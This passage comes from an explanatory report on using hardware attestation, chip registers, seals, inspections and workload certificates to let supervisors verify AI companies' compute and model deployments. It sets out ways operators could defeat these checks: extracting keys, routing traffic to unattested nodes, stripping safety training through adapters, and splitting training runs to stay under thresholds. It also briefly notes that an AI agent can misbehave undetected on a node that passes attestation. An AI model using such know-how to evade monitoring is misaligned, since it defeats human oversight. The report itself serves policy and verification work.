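A copy of the VM in the operator's own building fails attestation, because no physical TPM there has the data centre's certificate. The researchers built this version on Google Cloud servers and proved in a formal model that it withstands an attacker who controls all the host's software. The proof assumes nobody tampers with the hardware. DCEA depends on registers like TDX's RTMRs, which SEV-SNP lacks, so it doesn't yet work on AMD machines.

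DCEA is useful to a supervisor when an AI company rents servers from an unrelated cloud provider, because the certificate then shows that the node is in a building where the company's staff can't easily open the node. If the company owns the data centre, it issues the certificate itself, and the certificate proves only that the node is in the company's own building. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the data centre is a disinterested third party, which is false when the company under supervision owns it.

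### Registers of known machines

A supervisor can get some of the same benefit from a list of chips and their locations. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor system, an organisation reads each processor's identifier from evidence signed by the manufacturer and issues its own certificate for that identifier. A verifier checks the node's report as usual, then compares the report's identifier with the one in the certificate. If the operator relays a report from an unregistered machine, the identifiers differ.

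The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on an Intel TDX machine. Sakurai reports about 300 milliseconds for a vTPM quote and 550 for one from a physical TPM under DCEA. The system also covers AMD processors, whereas Intel's similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, covers only Intel processors. AMD's VLEK serves a similar purpose but is intended only for cloud providers.

The value of such a certificate depends on who signs it. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, which is sensible for a bank that trusts its staff. But if an AI company used the same tool to certify its own servers, the certificates would not show a supervisor whether the company had tampered with the servers. The supervisor, or an inspector who has seen the machines, would have to issue the certificates instead.

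The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of machines for parties that don't trust one another. According to Sakurai, members witness a machine's location in person, attach tamper-evident radio tags and vote on each addition. These steps are the valuable part for AI oversight, because a certificate that can be checked in five milliseconds doesn't show that anyone has seen the server in person. Sakurai, however, presents the cost and effort of the steps as a disadvantage.

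An operator could extract a server's keys before an inspector first sees it at enrolment, and the register would then list the compromised chip as clean. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's platform secrets when the organisation installs it, where the processor allows this. If the inspector supervises the reset, any keys the operator copied earlier should no longer work.

### Seals and inspections

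A register records where a server was on the day of the inspection. To discourage later tampering, the inspector can seal the server in a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows whether anyone has opened it. Installing an interposer requires access to the memory modules, so it should break the seal. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a governance proposal, would build such protection around the accelerators.

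The seal reveals tampering only when somebody inspects it. If the inspector returns every 90 days and the operator opens the server the day after a visit, the node could show false verdicts for 89 days. Replacing a faulty memory module involves opening the same part of the machine, so the supervisor and the operator would need a rule that an inspector attends such repairs, or that the node loses its trusted status until somebody has inspected and resealed it.

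An inspector can't open 10,000 servers every month, but random selection goes a long way against large-scale cheating. Suppose the inspector checks 300 of the 10,000 nodes, and that an inspection always reveals tampering. The chance of finding at least one of $k$ altered nodes is approximately

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^k$$

This gives a 95% chance of inspecting at least one altered node if the operator has altered 100, 26% for ten and 3% for one. Random inspection would therefore probably expose an operator who needs hundreds of nodes for an unreviewed model. It would probably miss a single altered node, which is enough to run many models. The inspector has to choose the nodes and arrive before the operator can remove the equipment. An operator who removes it in time still has the stolen keys.

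The supervisor should therefore treat an unexplained broken seal like a known key leak. That means adding the chip's identifier to the revocation list and considering every verdict since the last good inspection unproven. To restore the server, the operator has to reseal it and also reset the platform's secrets under supervision or, if the chip's permanent secret may have leaked, replace the processor.

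## What AI oversight can rest on node attestation

A supervisor checks nodes to answer broader questions about an AI system. Node attestation helps greatly with some of these questions and not at all with others. The table lists four questions that an auditor or regulator might ask.

| Question | What node attestation contributes | What else the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does this service run the audited model? | A match between the audited weights and the weights on each checked node | Evidence that users' requests go to the checked nodes |
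| Were the required safeguards loaded? | Hashes of the filters and their settings | Tests of the safeguards, and evidence that answers pass through them |
| Is this cluster training or serving? | A list of the programs that each node can run | Measurements of power and network traffic from outside the nodes |
| Is all large-scale compute declared? | Nothing about nodes that nobody has enrolled | Chip records, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers |

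### Does this service run the audited model?

If the example node reports the same weight hash as a model that an auditor has tested, the supervisor knows that the node loaded that model. But a service may run on many nodes. The operator could enrol 900 nodes with the audited model and send a tenth of its customers' requests to 100 other nodes that run a cheaper model. All 900 verdicts would be correct, but a claim that the service runs only the audited model would be false.

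Users' own software can close this gap. Google Cloud offers a toolkit with one part for the user's application and another for an inference server inside a TEE. The application sets up an attested connection before it sends a prompt, and only that server can decrypt the prompt. If every application required the audited model's hash, the 100 unattested nodes would receive no readable prompts. Checking only that the TEE is genuine and runs an authorised program would not be enough, because the operator might have authorised a different model.

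A supervisor can also pose as an ordinary customer. If one request in ten goes at random to an unattested node, 30 checks have about a 96% chance of reaching at least one. This works only if ordinary customers also ask for attestation. Otherwise the operator can identify the supervisor by its attestation requests and route them to an attested node.

Overseers sometimes need to investigate an answer that the model has already given, for example one that caused harm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware-backed workload certificates, which would cover this case. Unlike a quote, which describes the state of a node, a workload certificate describes a computation. The AI chips sign a statement that a particular model produced this text from this input, or that particular code and data produced this model. According to Baker and colleagues,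 developers have already built and open-sourced a limited version. Recognising the weights and data is harder, because an operator may disguise them. For instance, a program could scramble an unreviewed model in memory so that it doesn't look like a model.

A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that anyone can check, could show which model produced an answer without revealing the weights or requiring trust in a TEE. But *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, warns that producing such proofs slows inference by several orders of magnitude. At a slowdown of 1,000 times, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours.

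### Were the required safeguards loaded?

Developers build some safeguards into a model by training it to refuse certain requests, and the weight hash covers this training. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can remove these safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than \$0.20 were enough to compromise a model's safety training. Fine-tuned weights have a different hash, so a supervisor who checks the weights would notice the change. However, an operator can store the change in an adapter, a small separate file that the software applies to the model as it runs. The original weights then keep their approved hash, so the loader has to measure adapters as well or reject them.

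Other safeguards are separate programs, and the supervisor has to know where they run. *Beyond Training* compares how four companies filter their models' answers. Anthropic applies its own rules on its own servers. OpenAI provides its Moderation service as a separate interface, which a customer's software can call before or after it queries the model. If a regulator required a company to use this service in a medical chatbot, the company's code would determine whether the filter checked an answer. The supervisor would need evidence from the company's servers, because even perfect evidence from every OpenAI node would not show whether that code used the filter correctly. Amazon's filter is a configurable layer, so the supervisor has to check the customer's settings.

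A stronger approach makes the safeguard a condition for using the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes controlled deployment, in which the model leaves the developer's hardware only in encrypted form, and only approved devices with the required safeguards in place can decrypt it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) mentions a related idea, in which the program that runs the model would require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that recognises dangerous requests, before performing any inference. That would give the supervisor evidence about each request as well as what the node loaded at startup. The classifier could still approve a request that it should have blocked.

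An AI agent can also misbehave on a node whose measurements all match, because the measurements identify the agent's software and weights but not its actions.

### Is this cluster training or serving?

A supervisor may permit an operator to serve an approved model but not to train a new one. The same GPUs can do both, so the CPU and GPU reports don't show which one a node is doing. Software measurements can show this if each node runs a closed image, which contains only the inference program, keeps the weights on a read-only disk and accepts no new code. If every node in the cluster attests to this image, the operator has no program on the cluster that can train a model.

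Research clusters are harder to check. Their users change the code every day, and a typical container includes a general-purpose machine-learning library that can both train and run models. A supervisor can therefore learn little from the container's digest about how it is used. Allowing only closed images would rule out most research, so the supervisor may have to rely on signals from outside the nodes.

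Training leaves traces in a cluster's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used power, network bandwidth, processor activity and memory bandwidth to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false if training is rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs on a cluster are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 of the other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

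Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers work when an operator tries to fool them, so Ansari rates them as deployable only in clusters whose owners cooperate. Power alone is a cruder signal, because climate simulations and other scientific computing can also draw a lot of electricity for weeks. No published study gives the false-alarm rate for power alone. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving, because the cluster spends much of its time generating answers, as a serving cluster does.

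The supervisor could also examine the connections between chips, because training a large model usually requires fast links among many more GPUs than a single node contains, while the example node can serve a model by itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests encrypting the links between chips in a way that lets a cluster prove which chips it connects. The supervisor could then check that no group of fast-linked GPUs is larger than serving requires. New training methods weaken this check. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between computers on different continents. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can produce models that match the most advanced ones.

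Baker and colleagues also propose putting separate devices on the network to record a random sample of the data that servers exchange. The verifier compares this sample with the workload the operator declared. They also propose that trusted computers repeat random segments of a declared training run to check whether the results roughly match. Neither method relies on a signature from the chips under suspicion, which helps if the operator may have extracted their keys. Both need further research, because an operator could design code and data to deceive the checks.

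### Is all large-scale compute declared?

Attestation can't answer this question by itself, because unreported nodes send no evidence. Suppose that the operator has 10,000 enrolled nodes, which all pass, and another 2,000 in a building the supervisor has never heard of. The hidden nodes have no enrolled keys, receive no nonces and return no quotes. With $D$ for the declared nodes and $U$ for the undeclared ones, the supervisor receives

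$$E(D)$$

whether $U$ is empty or contains 2,000 nodes. A better TPM or TEE would make $E(D)$ more trustworthy, but it still would not depend on $U$.

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of rules on AI compute into four tasks:

- Confirm that the operator has described its declared workloads accurately.
- Confirm that those workloads comply with the rules.
- Rule out undeclared large workloads on known clusters.
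- Rule out hidden clusters.

Workload certificates could help with everything except hidden clusters. To detect undeclared workloads on known clusters, the certificates have to be complete as well as genuine, because an operator could delete the one that records a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues would use secure boot that the operator can't switch off, so that the chips always run software that issues the certificates.

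The supervisor can then add up the hours. A cluster of 8,000 GPUs has 5.76 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month. If the certificates cover 5.4 million, the remaining 360,000 would be enough to run 500 GPUs all month. Repairs and idle time may explain the difference, but the supervisor can ask the operator to show that they do. Power meters provide an independent check, since idle GPUs draw much less electricity than busy ones.

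For hidden clusters, the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the nodes:

| Method | How it could reveal or disable a hidden cluster | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records of each chip from factory to destruction | Chips are missing from their declared location | Old or smuggled chips may not be in the records |
| Electricity data and infrared images | A site uses more power or gives off more heat than its owner can explain | Other large computers look similar |
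| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | People who built or run the site report it | A small, loyal staff may keep the secret |
| National intelligence | Agencies find the site by their own means | Other countries can't easily check the finding |
| Chips that need a renewable licence | Unlicensed chips slow down or stop | Older chips lack the feature |

Chip records are practical because few factories can make advanced chips. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen that could make the most advanced kinds in 2023. Many chips can still escape these records through smuggling. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case about a network that smuggled at least \$160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. At \$30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues use for the H100, that is about 5,300 GPUs, enough for more than 650 nodes like the example. Baker and colleagues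 define large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months, so this network would have supplied a cluster of that size if all the GPUs had gone to one buyer.

An operator can also hide a large project by splitting it into small pieces. Ansari cites a model in which someone splits the training of BLOOM, a language model that took $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, into 58 runs of $10^{22}$ operations. If each run used a different company's servers, every run could stay below a reporting threshold. Even if every company's nodes attested perfectly, nobody would notice the whole project unless the companies shared their records.

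Chips with built-in licences would limit hidden clusters even if nobody found them. In one proposal Ansari describes, a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Whoever issues the licences could disable other people's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

A dishonest operator will look for the weakest of these checks. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the chances of detecting a violation in each of the four tasks, the overall chance is roughly

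$$P \approx \min(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4)$$

Suppose the first three are 90% and the chance of finding a hidden cluster is 30%. Better node attestation might raise the first three to 99%, but an operator who can build a hidden cluster would still face only a 30% risk of detection.

### Proposals to extend node attestation

Most proposals for making hardware evidence more useful to AI oversight come from researchers who work on AI policy and hardware security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* grew out of a workshop in August 2024. It covers verifiable cluster connections and licences, proof of a chip's location, and reports on training and serving, such as how much computing power a run used.

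Location checks rely on the speed of light. Servers in known places send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than \$1 million in total over several years. The method can suggest which country a chip is in but not which building, so it would help more with export controls than with finding a hidden room in a declared data centre.

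In a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip or group of chips would share a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chips would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the traffic and sign statements about it. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing key. The design therefore addresses physical attacks, which are largely out of scope for today's TEEs.

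A group of flexHEG devices could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number. The chip could also stop working unless its owner installs a firmware update every three months. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival countries can inspect it. They are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

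Baker and colleagues are more cautious about any method that relies on the AI chips. Their working paper, based partly on 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of verification. One is security features on the chips, which include node attestation. The others are network recorders, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to detect violations independently, so a flaw in the chips would not defeat the whole system.

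They consider on-chip evidence the most precise of the six but very hard to secure. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Software updates can't fix every such flaw, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost \$120 billion. Whistleblower programmes, by contrast, could start without any new hardware.

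### How ready these mechanisms are

Two surveys from 2026 rate such mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. Ansari published the first, on hardware and mainly on training, in April. *Beyond Training*, by the same author, followed in September and covers inference. These are the ratings closest to node attestation:

| Mechanism | Survey | Rating | Main reason |
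|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation and licensing on commercial TEEs | April | Near-term | GPUs already have signing keys and secure boot |
| The same, secure against a state with physical access | April | Requires R&D | Existing protections target cloud customers' needs |
| TEE attestation of workloads on AI chips | April | Requires R&D | Limited GPU coverage and side-channel attacks |
| FlexHEG-based claims | April | Requires R&D | Strong physical security could take years |
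| TEE attestation of inference | September | Near-term | The technology exists, but AI companies haven't built it into their services |
| Workload certificate for each answer | September | Requires R&D | No company has put it into production |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | September | Requires R&D | Proofs for large models cost too much |

The two ratings for TEE attestation differ partly because the tasks differ. A supervisor who checks inference may need evidence from one node, while a large training run can involve thousands of GPUs. NVIDIA now supports up to eight GPUs, so the limit on GPU coverage no longer applies to the example node, but the side-channel attacks remain a problem at any scale.

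In the September survey, "near-term" means roughly two to three years and "requires R&D" means five to ten. *Beyond Training* attributes the delay in attested inference to companies' product decisions rather than missing technology, so a legal requirement might shorten it. Changes to the chips take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which counts the operations a chip performs, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If chip makers started in late 2026, such chips would become common between about 2032 and 2034.

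A mechanism with a good rating may still fail against the party under supervision. *Beyond Training* tests each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles, such as the company that serves the model or an ordinary user. TEE attestation of inference is adequate against two of the twelve, partly effective against six and inadequate against one, and the other three don't apply. No mechanism in the survey is adequate against a state-level adversary that runs the service.

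The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms in *Beyond Training*, agreed on five, and differed by one point on the other two. This reasonably supports the broad categories, but a supervisor shouldn't give much weight to a one-point difference between two mechanisms.

### What AI companies offer

*Beyond Training* found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents confidential inference, based on the companies' documentation from 22 May 2026. This is consistent with the online essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, which cites Anthropic's research on the subject, not a product. Anthropic published its design in June 2025, describing the work as early and saying it was "too soon to forecast" which features it might offer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a longer report by Anthropic and the AI security company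 Pattern Labs, covers design principles and risks.

In Anthropic's design, a small trusted program called the loader runs in its own virtual machine. It decrypts prompts and weights, sends them to the AI chip and encrypts the results. Most other inference software runs outside the loader, where it can change often without exposing the data. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review the code. A TPM measures the loader's boot, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are correct.

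Anthropic relied on its cloud providers to protect the hypervisor and the building, because the technology for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips was not yet well established. The TPM evidence therefore depends on the provider as well as on Anthropic. Anthropic also ran the review process that decides which programs are acceptable, though it was exploring a version in which outside parties check the trusted code and run their own key servers. If a supervisor or an independent reviewer ran one of these servers and its key was necessary for decryption, Anthropic could not load the weights into trusted code that the outside party had not approved.

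Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute also ran a pilot of attested, confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools. The pilot tested a model, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's public service runs on attested nodes.

OpenAI's public position is similar. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, presents confidential computing and remote attestation as ways to enforce safety rules without giving staff routine access to users' data. The abstract, which doesn't announce a service, calls this an open area of exploration and lists software updates, incidents and users' appeals among the unsolved problems.

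Other companies already sell or run attested inference. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Model Vault Encrypted, which runs a model inside a confidential VM. Intel's verification service checks the attestation evidence, and the customer can examine the result before sending any data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names Apple, Google and Meta as companies with private AI clouds in production, and speculates that OpenAI and Anthropic are building them.

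These services mainly promise customers that nobody else can read their prompts. A supervisor could use the same attestation evidence, but only if it also covers the model and its safeguards, and if an independent party approves the reference values.

### Existing rules rely on self-reported compute

None of the compute rules in Ansari's two surveys requires node attestation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer also reports how much computing power it used, but the Act provides no independent technical way to check the figure.

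US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but the government revoked the order in January 2025. In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements. *Beyond Training* adds that none of these thresholds covers the computing power a model uses after deployment, even though attestation is closest to practical use there. A developer can therefore comply with them without producing any attestation quotes.

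International agreements had not gone further by April 2026, when Ansari described proposals for treaties with hardware verification as conceptual or in early negotiation. The two surveys concentrate on compute thresholds, export controls and proposed treaties, so they could have missed an attestation requirement in a government contract or in one industry's rules. Where no such requirement applies, a supervisor who wants signed evidence from an operator's nodes needs the operator's agreement, for example as a condition of a contract or an audit.
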